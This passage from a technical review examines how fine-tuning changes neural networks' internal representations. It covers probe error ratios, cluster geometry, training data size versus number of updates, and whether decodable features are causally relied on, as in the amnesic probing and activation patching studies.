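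In more recent work on larger networks, the layers that changed most were not the best ones to train. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared language models before and after training to follow instructions. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo2, similarity (CKA) between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer, much as in the MNLI network. But when they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA on its middle layers only, it solved 37.5% of a set of school maths problems, against 28% with LoRA on every layer. Restricting training to the top or bottom fifth of the layers made results worse.

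The layers that fine-tuning changes most also do not reliably contain the components that produce the answer. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models on sentiment, translation and question answering, including SQuAD. They estimated how much each connection between components mattered by corrupting the input, for example by masking the answer in a SQuAD passage, and calculating how far the resulting change along that connection would shift the output. As a check, they disrupted the top-ranked connections directly, which hurt performance much more than disrupting the same number of random ones. The layers with the most important components were largely uncorrelated with the layers that fine-tuning had changed most, so a similarity curve that shows where a network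 differs from its original is a poor guide to which layers matter most for its output.

### Fine-tuning data or ordinary sentences

The similarity scores above come from Wikipedia sentences, which resemble BERT's pretraining data. Merchant and colleagues repeated the analysis with held-out MNLI sentence pairs for the MNLI network and held-out question-passage pairs for the SQuAD network. In both cases, fine-tuning had changed the activations considerably more on these inputs than on Wikipedia sentences, although the changes were still concentrated in the upper layers. (A later section describes a theory that predicts such a gap.) Single MNLI sentences and SQuAD questions without their passages gave similar trends, so the paired format did not explain the larger changes. Memorisation did not explain them either, since the scores barely changed when the inputs came from the training sets.

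The sentences for the eight edge probes came from general linguistic corpora, not from MNLI or SQuAD, so the ratios in the table may understate what happened on the inputs the networks were trained to handle. Checking this would require labels for MNLI and SQuAD sentences. An automatic parser could provide them, and its mistakes would at least be the same for both networks.

Probing only on the fine-tuning corpus can overstate how much parsing training improves BERT's encoding of grammar in general. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues trained dependency parsers on several corpora and saw the greatest improvement in tree structure for the one trained on the Penn Treebank, which they also used for their probes. They attribute the extra gain to that overlap.

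### Early layers that probes score near chance

So far a low probe error has meant that a layer holds something of interest. In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) tested whether a high error means that a layer has nothing to offer the task. They used BERT on three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether a passage answers a question, and deciding whether a sentence is grammatical.

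They first trained linear probes for each task on every layer of the frozen network, averaging over tokens. Accuracy on all three tasks was near chance for the first six layers. Then they kept the pretrained weights in the first k layers, replaced all later layers with random weights, and fine-tuned the entire network. Unlike truncation, this keeps the network the same size, so only the starting weights differ between values of k. With enough fine-tuning data, keeping the first six layers gave large gains over starting every layer at random, even though probes on those layers had scored near chance.

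This is because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, while a probe tests only activations. The early layers may compute something that does not separate good reviews from bad ones by itself but that later layers can learn to use to tell them apart. In a table of probe errors for a two-way task, such a layer would show an error near 50% for the frozen network. If its ratio after fine-tuning were close to 1, the layer would appear to play no part in the task.

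The amount of fine-tuning data changes which layers' pretrained weights matter. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned on 500, 5,000 and 50,000 examples (the grammaticality dataset was too small for the last). With plenty of data, most of the benefit came from the early layers' pretrained weights, perhaps because the network could relearn the later ones. With only 500 examples, the benefit of each layer followed the probe accuracies much more closely. The researchers suggest that a network can make few useful updates on so little data before it overfits, so it must rely on features that are already easy to extract. Probe accuracy on a frozen network is therefore a better guide to which layers help fine-tuning when labelled data is scarce.

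They also varied the position of the pretrained layers, using 5,000 examples. Randomising a single layer made little difference in nearly every case, so the other layers can generally make up for the loss of one. Randomising blocks of three layers did more damage, and the most damaging position depended on the task. For matching questions to passages, almost all the benefit of pretraining came from the first four layers, while sentiment analysis suffered most from losing middle layers. When they kept all 12 pretrained layers but shuffled their order before fine-tuning, BERT did on average little better than a randomly initialised network. Much of the benefit of pretraining therefore depends on how each layer uses the output of the one before it, which a probe on any single layer does not measure.

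## Label clusters, training-set size and where grammar is stored

Fine-tuning BERT on different tasks changes its probe errors by different amounts, but the tasks also differ in how much training they involve. MNLI, for example, has about a hundred times as many examples as some other commonly used datasets. A change in probe error also doesn't show how the activations moved. Researchers have investigated these issues by measuring the distances between groups of activations with different labels, varying the amount of fine-tuning, and comparing how many layers up each network a feature can still be detected.

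### Distances between label clusters

A probe's accuracy depends partly on the probe's own training. *DirectProbe* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) found that accuracy could vary by about 8% between training runs of the same classifier on the same task. The paper's method, also called DirectProbe, instead describes how the labelled points are arranged. Each example starts as its own cluster. The algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest clusters that share a label, unless the convex hull of the merged cluster (the smallest convex region containing its points) would overlap a cluster with a different label. It stops when no more merges are possible.

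If this leaves one cluster per label, a linear classifier can separate the labels. If it leaves more clusters than labels, at least one label is scattered among the others, and a classifier needs curved boundaries. The distance between two clusters is the width of the widest empty band that fits between them.

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, applied this method to five sizes of BERT, from 2 layers to 12. Their main comparisons probe for the same task the model was fine-tuned on, whereas Merchant and colleagues mostly probed for other features. Two of the tasks involve classifying what a preposition such as "for" means in its sentence, under two related sets of labels called role and function. The table gives the error rates, in per cent, of two-layer neural probes on the last layer of BERT-base. The error ratios here and below are calculated from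 the published accuracies.

| Task | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Ratio | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 6.61 | 4.32 | 0.65 | 4,323 |
| Dependencies | 10.61 | 5.24 | 0.49 | 4,122 |
| Preposition function | 12.25 | 10.42 | 0.85 | 457 |
| Preposition role | 25.51 | 18.86 | 0.74 | 457 |
| Question type | 14.76 | 9.64 | 0.65 | 500 |

Fine-tuning simplified the geometry of the smallest BERT's last layer, which needed 3,936 clusters for 17 parts of speech before fine-tuning and only 20 afterwards. But the probe's error fell only from 9.24% to 8.33%. One reason may be that the neural probe could already draw curved boundaries. Another may be that the clusters describe training examples, while the error is measured on test examples.

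Before fine-tuning, BERT-base's activations already formed one cluster per label on every task except question type, so the training examples for those tasks were separable. Fine-tuning still increased the distance between each label's cluster and its nearest neighbour in the last layer, although some distances shrank temporarily during training. Zhou and Srikumar suggest that wider gaps allow more classifiers to fit the training data, which makes it easier to find one that generalises.

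However, the size of the gaps is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning helps. In the original DirectProbe experiments, fine-tuning increased the smallest gap between clusters about 11-fold for semantic relations between nouns and 2.6-fold for parts of speech. The error ratios were 0.76 and 0.63 respectively, so the task with the smaller increase had the larger proportional gain. Raw distances also grow with the overall scale of the activations, which doesn't affect an unregularised linear probe. But Zhou and Srikumar found that the clusters moved in different directions and by different amounts, so scaling can't be the whole explanation.

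To test whether the clusters kept their overall arrangement, they measured the distance between every pair of labels (136 distances for 17 parts of speech) before and after fine-tuning, then correlated the two sets. The correlation stayed above 0.5 even in the upper layers, where the clusters moved furthest. They conclude that fine-tuning largely preserves the clusters' relative positions. That is generous for the lowest correlations, since at 0.5 one set of distances accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other.

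### When the probe does worse

Across five networks and five tasks, Zhou and Srikumar found only one case in which fine-tuning on a task lowered probe accuracy for that task. In the 4-layer BERT-small, accuracy on preposition function fell from 86.26% to 85.08%. The correlation between label distances in the training set and those in the test set also fell, from 0.82 to 0.44, the lowest value in the study. They conjecture that this divergence between the training and test sets can harm generalisation.

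The evidence for this is weak. With 457 test prepositions, the drop is about five extra errors, which could easily be chance. The same correlation fell in every measurable case, including BERT-base on preposition role, where it dropped to 0.52 while probe accuracy rose by almost seven points.

A stronger test of the distance explanation was to fine-tune BERT-base on one task and probe it for another. The table shows how many of the 40 preposition function labels moved further from their nearest neighbour.

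| Fine-tuned on | Labels further away | Labels closer | Mean change in distance | Probe error (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (frozen) | – | – | – | 12.25 | 1.00 |
| Preposition function | 40 | 0 | +5.29 | 10.42 | 0.85 |
| Preposition role | 27 | 13 | +1.02 | 11.47 | 0.94 |
| Parts of speech | 0 | 40 | −1.68 | 16.76 | 1.37 |

Part-of-speech tagging gives all prepositions the same tag, so training on it pushes their representations closer together. This leaves less space between the labels that the probe for preposition meaning has to separate. The probe's errors rose from about 56 to 77, an increase just short of significance at the usual 95% level if the counts are treated as independent. The smaller differences in the table could be noise, but the distances and errors are in the order expected from this explanation.

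Work on molecules also suggests that the changes are largest for features relevant to the new task. Karnysheva, Klakow and Lee (2026), in *Probing Chemical Language Models*, probed eight networks pretrained on molecules written as text, before and after fine-tuning them to predict how readily a molecule dissolves in fats. Probing results changed more for groups of substructures that chemists consider important for this property than for the rest, mostly in the upper layers. Carboxylic acids, which make a molecule much less soluble in fats, became easier to decode in nearly all the networks.

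### More examples or more updates?

Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, tested how much of the change in probe accuracy depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned BERT-base on five datasets: MRPC (3,600 sentence pairs, labelled as paraphrases or not), CoLA (8,500 sentences, labelled for grammatical acceptability), SST-2 (67,000 film-review excerpts, labelled for sentiment), QQP (364,000 question pairs, labelled as duplicates or not) and MNLI (393,000 sentence pairs). They then repeated the training on random subsets of 7,000, 2,500 and 1,000 examples.

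One of their linear probes detected whether two neighbouring words in a sentence were swapped. The table gives the probe's error on the frozen network in per cent, then the error ratio after each kind of training.

| Layer | Frozen error | QQP, all | QQP, 7,000 | MNLI, all | MNLI, 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46.40 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| 7 | 24.07 | 1.52 | 1.06 | 1.33 | 1.07 |
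| 11 | 17.61 | 2.53 | 1.21 | 1.98 | 1.37 |
| 12 | 16.77 | 2.74 | 1.34 | 2.16 | 1.53 |

After fine-tuning on all of QQP, the probe's accuracy at the last layer fell from 83.23% to 54.11%, which is 88% of the way to chance. With 7,000 examples, it fell by less than six points. The ratios near 1 at layer 2 mean little, because even chance-level error would give a ratio of only 1.08 there.

The full datasets contain more varied examples than the subsets, and five passes through them involve many more updates to the weights. To separate the effects of these two differences, Mehrafarin and colleagues trained on the full QQP and MNLI datasets for a single pass and on the subsets for the same number of updates. For QQP, this meant going through the subset's 7,000 examples about 52 times.

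The gap nearly vanished when the number of updates was the same. Last-layer accuracy on swapped words was 73.25% after one pass through QQP and 73.15% after as many updates on 7,000 examples. For MNLI, the figures were 65.82% and 67.30%. Training repeatedly on a small dataset therefore lowered accuracy about as much as training once on a large one, which suggests that the number of updates was the main cause of the drop.

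The task still matters when the training sets are the same size. After 7,000 examples each, accuracy at detecting swapped words was 6 points higher in the CoLA network than in the frozen one and 9 points lower in the MNLI network. CoLA presumably helps because swapping two words usually makes a sentence ungrammatical. The two large tasks, QQP and MNLI, also differed in how they responded to more training. Extending it from one pass to as many as five lowered accuracy by 19 points for QQP but only 2 for MNLI. Part of that difference may come from the choice of checkpoint, because in the five-pass runs Mehrafarin and colleagues kept the version that did best on validation data, which may not have been the last one.

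### Recovering lost accuracy

Mehrafarin and colleagues then asked whether more fine-tuning could reverse these changes. They trained networks on two tasks in succession, sometimes returning to the first. A network trained on CoLA, then SST-2, then CoLA again had about the same probe accuracy as one trained on CoLA alone. But a final round of training on MRPC did not undo the effect of QQP, whose dataset is a hundred times larger.

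"Recovery" means returning to the accuracy of a network trained only on the last task, not to that of the frozen network. Success does not show that the information had survived in the weights, since CoLA training by itself improves the detection of swapped words and could have taught it again. The failure with MRPC does not show that the loss was permanent either, because a few passes through 3,600 pairs involve far fewer updates than training on QQP. Given the results with equal numbers of updates, the natural next test would be to repeat MRPC until the number of updates matched QQP's.

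### Grammar in BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet

The networks also differ from one another. In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) fine-tuned BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa (which has BERT's architecture but a different pretraining recipe) on six tasks, with three runs each. They trained linear probes on every layer to predict parts of speech, short phrases and semantic tags.

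In BERT, probe accuracy generally changed little through layer 9 and then fell by an amount that depended on the task, though with MNLI the decline began between layers 5 and 7. In RoBERTa and XLNet, accuracy began to fall as early as layer 5, and the largest drops were more than 35% in RoBERTa and more than 70% in XLNet. Durrani and colleagues conclude that linguistic knowledge becomes localised in the lower layers, leaving the upper ones for the new task. *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers* (Merlin, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar shift towards shallow layers in image networks.

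In a layer-by-layer plot of error ratios, such a shift appears as a curve that stays near 1 in the lower layers and rises above 1 in the upper ones. The rise can be steep. If a frozen network's top layer gives the right part of speech for 95% of words, a drop of 35 points multiplies the error by 8, and one of 70 points multiplies it by 15. Small losses in lower layers can also be visible where the frozen error is low. After fine-tuning, no layer of RoBERTa or XLNet quite regained its original accuracy, though the shortfall was under 2 points.

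This curve does not show that information moved downwards, because the lower layers would then have become easier to decode and their ratios would have fallen below 1. Fayyaz and colleagues computed a "centre of gravity" for each feature by averaging the layer numbers, weighted by how well each layer encodes the feature. After MNLI training it usually moved to an earlier layer, most of all in XLNet. This does not show downward movement either, because the centre also shifts when the upper layers lose information. If four layers each score 10, for example, the centre is at 2.5. If the last score then falls to 5, the centre moves to 2.29 although no other layer has changed. In their XLNet results, dependencies became harder to extract even at layers 1 to 8, where description lengths rose by 4% to 12%, but the upper layers lost much more.

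Durrani and colleagues also examined single coordinates of the activations, which they call neurons. They ranked all 9,984 neurons in each network by their weights in a part-of-speech probe and trained new probes on the top 5% and the bottom 5%. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

| Network | Top 5%, frozen | Top 5%, after SST-2 | Bottom 5%, frozen | Bottom 5%, after SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
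| BERT | 96.0 | 95.9 | 94.9 | 94.2 |
| RoBERTa | 96.7 | 95.6 | 95.3 | 60.4 |
| XLNet | 96.5 | 95.0 | 91.2 | 35.2 |

Before fine-tuning, even the least useful neurons supported a good part-of-speech tagger, so the part-of-speech information was highly redundant. Fine-tuning left this redundancy almost intact in BERT but removed much of it in RoBERTa and XLNet. The best neurons in those two networks still supported accurate tagging, so the change is better described as a loss of redundancy than as forgetting. More of these neurons were in the lower layers after fine-tuning.

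Durrani and colleagues' explanation of the differences between tasks is more doubtful. Grammatical information remained in the upper layers after training on MRPC, RTE and STS-B, but declined there after SST-2, QNLI and MNLI. They suggest that the first three tasks depend more on linguistic knowledge. But those three datasets also have fewer than 10,000 training examples each, while the other three have 67,000 or more. Training on less data involves fewer updates, which could produce the same pattern, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. The differences between networks are more reliable evidence, because all three networks were trained on the same tasks with identical settings.

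Durrani and colleagues also removed either the top six or the bottom six layers. On MNLI, removing the bottom six lowered task accuracy by 5.6 points for BERT, 17.9 for XLNet and 24.8 for RoBERTa, while removing the top six lowered it by less than 3 points for each network. They take this as a sign that RoBERTa and XLNet hold their linguistic knowledge mainly in the lower layers. However, whatever the lower layers contain, removing them also takes away the inputs that the upper layers learned to process. The QNLI results also fit this interpretation poorly. The accuracy of XLNet's bottom neurons fell furthest on that task, to 10.3%, yet removing the bottom six layers lowered task accuracy by the same 7.4 points for XLNet and BERT.

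### Attention patterns and layer outputs

Fine-tuning can change a layer's output by changing which tokens the network moves information between, or by changing what it computes from the same tokens. Hao, Dong and colleagues measured attention and output separately in the 24-layer BERT-large in *Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning* (2020). They used Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to compare how each token distributed its attention over the others before and after fine-tuning. The attention patterns barely changed in the lower and middle layers but changed drastically in the last ones.

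Hao and colleagues compared the layers' outputs using SVCCA, which finds the directions in two sets of activations that correlate best and averages the correlations. The difference between the fine-tuned and frozen networks grew steadily towards the top layer. Each layer's output also reflects changes in the layers below it, so this trend alone doesn't show which layers caused the difference. To find out, they restored the pretrained weights of one layer at a time and measured how far the network's final activations moved. Restoring any of the layers up to about the tenth had little effect, while restoring a middle or late layer had more.

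The middle layers therefore contributed to the new output while attending to much the same tokens as before, so an analysis of attention patterns alone would miss their contribution. It most likely comes from the feedforward modules or from the content that attention carries between tokens, but the experiment does not separate these.

Some of the change in the upper layers is also specific to a single training run. When Hao and colleagues fine-tuned twice with the same data and settings but different random seeds, the two networks stayed similar in the lower layers and diverged towards the top. Repeating the fine-tuning with different seeds therefore matters most for the upper layers in a ratio curve.

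### Matching the training runs

Matching sample counts alone does not make two ratio curves comparable, because the number of updates also depends on the batch size and the number of passes. Fayyaz et al. and Hao et al. both fine-tuned on MNLI, but their reported settings imply about 61,000 updates for Fayyaz et al. and 18,000 for Hao et al. Hao et al. also fine-tuned on MRPC, for only about 1,100 updates and at a third of the learning rate they used for MNLI. A difference between their MNLI and MRPC curves could therefore come from the tasks or from the amount of training.

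The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also matters. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), small networks learned English and then trained on Spanish until they all reached the same loss. Lower learning rates required more updates but caused less forgetting of English. This is consistent with Mehrafarin and colleagues' finding that more updates do more damage, because they kept the learning rate fixed.

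Multiplying the number of updates by the learning rate does not fully solve the problem. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports that curves of a network's output behaviour at three learning rates coincide when plotted against this product. If forgetting followed the same rule, the networks that reached the same loss in Spanish should have forgotten about equal amounts of English, but they did not. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) offers the explanation that, at each step, the loss and the drift of the pretrained features scale differently with the learning rate. Two runs can therefore match in task performance but differ in how much their activations have changed.

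A study should therefore report the number of distinct training examples, the batch size, the number of updates before the probed checkpoint, the learning rate and its schedule, and the pooling rule. Probing several checkpoints from each run, as Pérez-Mayos and colleagues did, is better still because it lets others compare two networks after equal numbers of updates or at equal task accuracy.

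## Shape, texture and colour in image networks, and what they show about reliance

Researchers can only guess which features a task requires when it uses natural sentences. Durrani and colleagues, for example, supposed that some of their tasks depended more on grammar than others, but could not check. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made artificial images, so they knew exactly which features predicted the label and could compare them with the features the network represented. In one experiment they also measured reliance, the degree to which the network's output depends causally on a feature.

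### Images with known features

Hermann and Lampinen used two sets of images, called Navon and Trifeature. In a Navon image, small copies of one letter form the outline of a large one, such as a big A made of little Ts. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. Each pair of different letters appears in five positions, which gives 3,250 images. A Trifeature image shows one object with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and the set contains 100 versions of each of the 1,000 combinations.

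Two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, were trained to name one feature of an image (its shape, texture or colour), called the target, and ignore the other two. The validation images always had values of the ignored features that did not appear in the training images. For example, a network that learned to name colours from squares and circles might be tested on triangles.

They then trained linear probes for every feature on AlexNet's last convolutional layer and the two fully connected layers after it, and on ResNet-50's final activations before and after pooling.

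The baseline in these experiments is an untrained network with random weights, so the comparison measures everything the network learned. A comparison with a frozen pretrained network would measure only what fine-tuning added. The effect sizes therefore don't apply to fine-tuning, and because only the upper layers were probed, the results provide little evidence about how the effects vary with depth. The relationship between decodability and reliance should apply better, because it concerns how to interpret a probe on any network.

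### What training strengthened and weakened

Much could be decoded from the networks before any training. In the Trifeature images, probes did best on colour, then shape, then texture, and colour was perfectly decodable from both ResNet-50 and AlexNet's last convolutional layer. In the Navon images, probes on that AlexNet layer identified both the large and the small letter with over 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%. On ResNet-50, accuracy was about 25%.

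Training made the target feature more decodable wherever decoding accuracy was not already at ceiling. The other features became less decodable but stayed above chance. Both architectures showed this pattern on both sets of images.

Hermann and Lampinen do not compute an error ratio, and these baselines would distort one. Where the untrained network's colour probe makes no errors, the ratio would require dividing by zero. For Navon letters in ResNet-50, the untrained error is about 75% and chance error is 95.7%, so even complete loss of the feature would give a ratio of only 1.28. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the same loss would give a ratio of at least 2.4.

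Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *From Colors to Classes* when they compared fine-tuned networks with pretrained ones. They fine-tuned three vision transformers and a ResNet-50 to recognise 200 species of bird or eight types of blood cell. They labelled each neuron with the word that best matched the images that activated it most, instead of training probes. Fine-tuning generally reduced the number of different words and shifted them towards the new task. This doesn't show that the other concepts were gone, since a linear probe can detect a concept by combining weak signals from many neurons that have no clear label.

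### When two features predict the label

Hermann and Lampinen next made two features equally useful. In one version of the Trifeature images, every shape had its own colour, so a network could learn the labels from either one. They probed the trained networks with images in which the features were uncorrelated, because otherwise a probe for shape could have succeeded by using colour.

In the trained networks, colour was much more decodable than shape, and when shape and texture were the matched pair, shape was much more decodable than texture. The untrained networks showed the same order. The less decodable feature sometimes fell below its untrained level, as shape did in two of AlexNet's three probed layers and in ResNet-50 after pooling. A feature can therefore predict the label perfectly and still have an error ratio above 1.

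In further experiments, one feature always predicted the label and another predicted it only some of the time. The weaker predictor was generally no more decodable than in an untrained network, and its decodability hardly depended on how often it matched the label. It became slightly more decodable only when it matched the label 90% of the time. A feature's decodability is therefore a poor guide to how strongly it was correlated with the label in training.

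Hermann and Lampinen measured reliance in a simpler experiment without images. Each input was a string of 32 bits containing two features. The easy feature was a linear function of the first 16 bits. The hard feature was the parity of two of the other bits (whether they differed), which no weighted sum of the bits can reveal. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did. They trained a small five-layer network, then tested it on data in which only one feature still predicted the label. The network's accuracy on that data shows how much it relies on that feature.

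When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard feature, even though the hard feature predicted the label better. This is also consistent with the untrained baseline, where the easy feature could be decoded with about 75% accuracy and the hard feature only at chance level.

Probes could decode the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for the task. They could decode the hard one reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. Decodability is therefore better evidence of reliance for features that a network must learn to compute than for those it has from the start.

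### Extractability before fine-tuning

Fine-tuned networks also seem to prefer features that were easy to extract to begin with. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, call this property extractability and measure it by description length, the metric that Fayyaz and colleagues applied to BERT's layers. Lovering and colleagues train the whole pretrained network along with the classifier, so their version measures how readily fine-tuning can pick up a feature, which is not quite the same as how well a probe can decode it from frozen activations.

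They built 20 datasets for judging whether sentences are grammatical. In each, a target feature determines the label and a spurious feature usually accompanies it. For example, "ever" is correct in "No student ever resigned" but not in "The student who was not wrong ever resigned". The target feature is whether the negation applies to "ever", and the spurious feature is whether the sentence contains a negative word. The second sentence has the spurious feature without the target feature, so it is a counterexample to the shortcut of looking only for a negative word.

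Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned several language networks on datasets of 2,000 sentences, varying the share of counterexamples from 0% to 50%. For each dataset, they recorded the smallest share at which the network classified almost perfectly. They compared this share with the description length of the spurious feature divided by that of the target, a ratio that is higher when the target is relatively easy to extract. Networks tended to need fewer counterexamples when the ratio was higher, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2.

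This may explain why networks fine-tuned on MNLI use word overlap as a shortcut even though probes can decode much better features from BERT. A decodable feature can still be harder to extract than a competing one. Lovering and colleagues caution that they have shown only that extractability correlates with reliance, not that it causes it. They suggest testing for causation by first training a network on an intermediate task that makes the target feature easier to extract.

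In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from a score for its output instead of from correct answers. They rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively if the prompt had the target feature and negatively if it did not. Where the target feature was easiest to extract, GPT-2 needed no counterexamples to earn a high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature. It needed 1% counterexamples where the ratio of description lengths was 0.65, and 5% where it was 0.57.

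In the hardest task, with a ratio of 0.19, the target feature was an even number of spaces near the start of the prompt. GPT-2 needed 50% counterexamples, but this result probably overstates what it learned. At that level, its reward fell sharply on prompts with both features, and Cruz and colleagues suspect that it had learned to write negatively whatever the prompt. Doing so earns a high reward on counterexamples without any reliance on the target. They also tested only one spurious feature at a time and excluded runs that failed to learn the basic task.

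Extractability is a property of the network before fine-tuning, so researchers can use it to predict reliance. An error ratio describes how fine-tuning changed the representation, but it may not show which features the fine-tuned network uses.

### More decodable, so relied on?

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode only what their task needs. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it couldn't help the encoders distinguish the answers. They trained other encoders on the same number of ordinary pairs.

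Probes for tense did about equally well whether the encoders were trained on past-tense pairs or ordinary ones. For one encoder, a recurrent network with outputs averaged over words, accuracy was 82.79% after training on past-tense pairs and 82.93% after training on ordinary ones, an error ratio of 1.01 (calculated here, like the other ratios in this section). Most of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. In a related comparison, replacing these vectors with random ones before training lowered the same encoder's probe accuracy from 82.48% to 61.4%.

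The control was imperfect, because Ravichander and colleagues selected the pairs automatically, and their tense labels agreed with an existing benchmark only 89% of the time. They also built an artificial task to test when networks encode features that are not required. The network received two strings of letters and had to decide whether both began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. The researchers inserted a *c* at a random later position in half the strings, so its presence was irrelevant to the task. The network got every answer right, and a probe could still detect whether a string contained a *c* with 90.3% accuracy, compared with 50.2% for always guessing the more common answer.

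By itself, this shows only that a decodable feature can be irrelevant, not that an irrelevant feature can become more decodable. Their attempt to remove the *c* gives evidence on the second point. They trained new copies of the network with an adversary, a classifier that tries to detect the *c* while the network learns to defeat it. The adversary did no better than guessing, but a separate probe trained afterwards detected the *c* with 94.5% to 100% accuracy. At all six strengths of the adversarial penalty, the probe did better than on the network trained without an adversary, with between 0 and 0.57 times as many errors. Task accuracy never fell below 99.98%. The *c* therefore became easier to decode during training designed to hide it, although it was irrelevant to the task in both cases.

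*Debiasing*, which means training a network not to use a shortcut, can apparently have the same effect in language networks. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports this for shortcuts based on word overlap and negation. The ratio for a shortcut can therefore be below 1 even when the network relies on it less.

Even when a network uses a property, the directions a probe reads may not be the ones the network uses. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for the truth of statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Removing components that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number that mattered only to the probe changed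 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

### Less decodable, so ignored?

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches between decodability and causality in both directions within a single network. They fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles in simple images, and it reached 100% accuracy on counts from 1 to 10. At each layer, they trained linear probes to predict the count from one of three kinds of token: a token for a part of the image containing an object, a token for an empty part, or the summary token used for classification.

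To test causal effects, they used activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one image into a run on another. If the answer moves towards the first image's answer, the copied activations influence the output. For example, they took an image with objects A and B and another with only A, then copied the token for object A from the first run into the second. Object A was the same in both images, so the copied token could change the count only if it carried information about the rest of the scene.

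| Token | Middle layers: count decodable? | Middle layers: patching changes the answer? | Final layers: count decodable? | Final layers: patching changes the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Weakly | Yes | Yes, over 90% | No |
| Summary | Yes, about 90% | No | Yes, over 90% | Yes |

Copying object A's token in the middle layers changed the answer from 1 to 2, although probes could recover little about the count from such tokens. In the final layers, the probes were accurate but patching had no effect. Patching had no effect there partly because the classifier in a standard vision transformer reads only the summary token, so whatever the object tokens contain after the last exchange of information between tokens can't reach the output.

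The count may have been only weakly decodable in the middle layers because the probe had to name it exactly, while patching only had to make the network favour 2 over 1, for which rough information might be enough. Copying the rectangle's token from an image with three objects into a run with only the rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3, which fits this explanation. Huang and Chang saw similar patterns in 20 pairs of images, but all in one trained network.

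The parity feature in Hermann and Lampinen's bit strings is a clearer example, because a linear probe on the raw input can decode it no better than chance, yet the network can learn to compute it and rely on it. As with BERT's early layers, a linear probe can miss information that later layers use.

Layer curves have the same weakness when researchers use them to find where a network uses a feature. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the image-and-text model Chameleon-7B scored 100% at all 32 layers. Changing the activations along the direction being tested had its largest effect at layer 5, which could not be seen from the probe's accuracy.

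### Erasing a feature

A more direct way to measure reliance is to remove the feature from the activations and see whether the network gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until probes did no better than guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer.

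Removing anything from a layer can hurt performance, so they compared the result with that of removing the same number of random directions. They also gave the erased property back as an extra input and retrained the word-prediction layer. If performance recovered, the missing property could explain the drop.

Elazar and colleagues' erasure method was crude, removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions for grammatical dependencies. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments with more precise erasers. The table gives word-prediction accuracy in per cent, which was about 94% before erasure. The probe and repeated-erasure results are from Elazar and colleagues, and the LEACE results from Dobrzeniecka and colleagues.

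| Property | Probe accuracy | Repeated erasure | As many random directions | LEACE | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 90.2 | 94.0 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | – | – |

BERT's word predictions did not depend on where phrases start, although a probe could decode this with 85% accuracy. The same was true of where phrases end. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much erasing the property harmed BERT's predictions, though six properties are too few to rule out a relationship.

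The LEACE results confirm that BERT uses dependencies and parts of speech, but much less than the original experiment suggested. The apparent drop from removing dependencies shrinks from 87 points to 7. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reran the original method, random directions did more damage than the chosen ones for two of the three properties, so that method could not show that BERT relies on either one.

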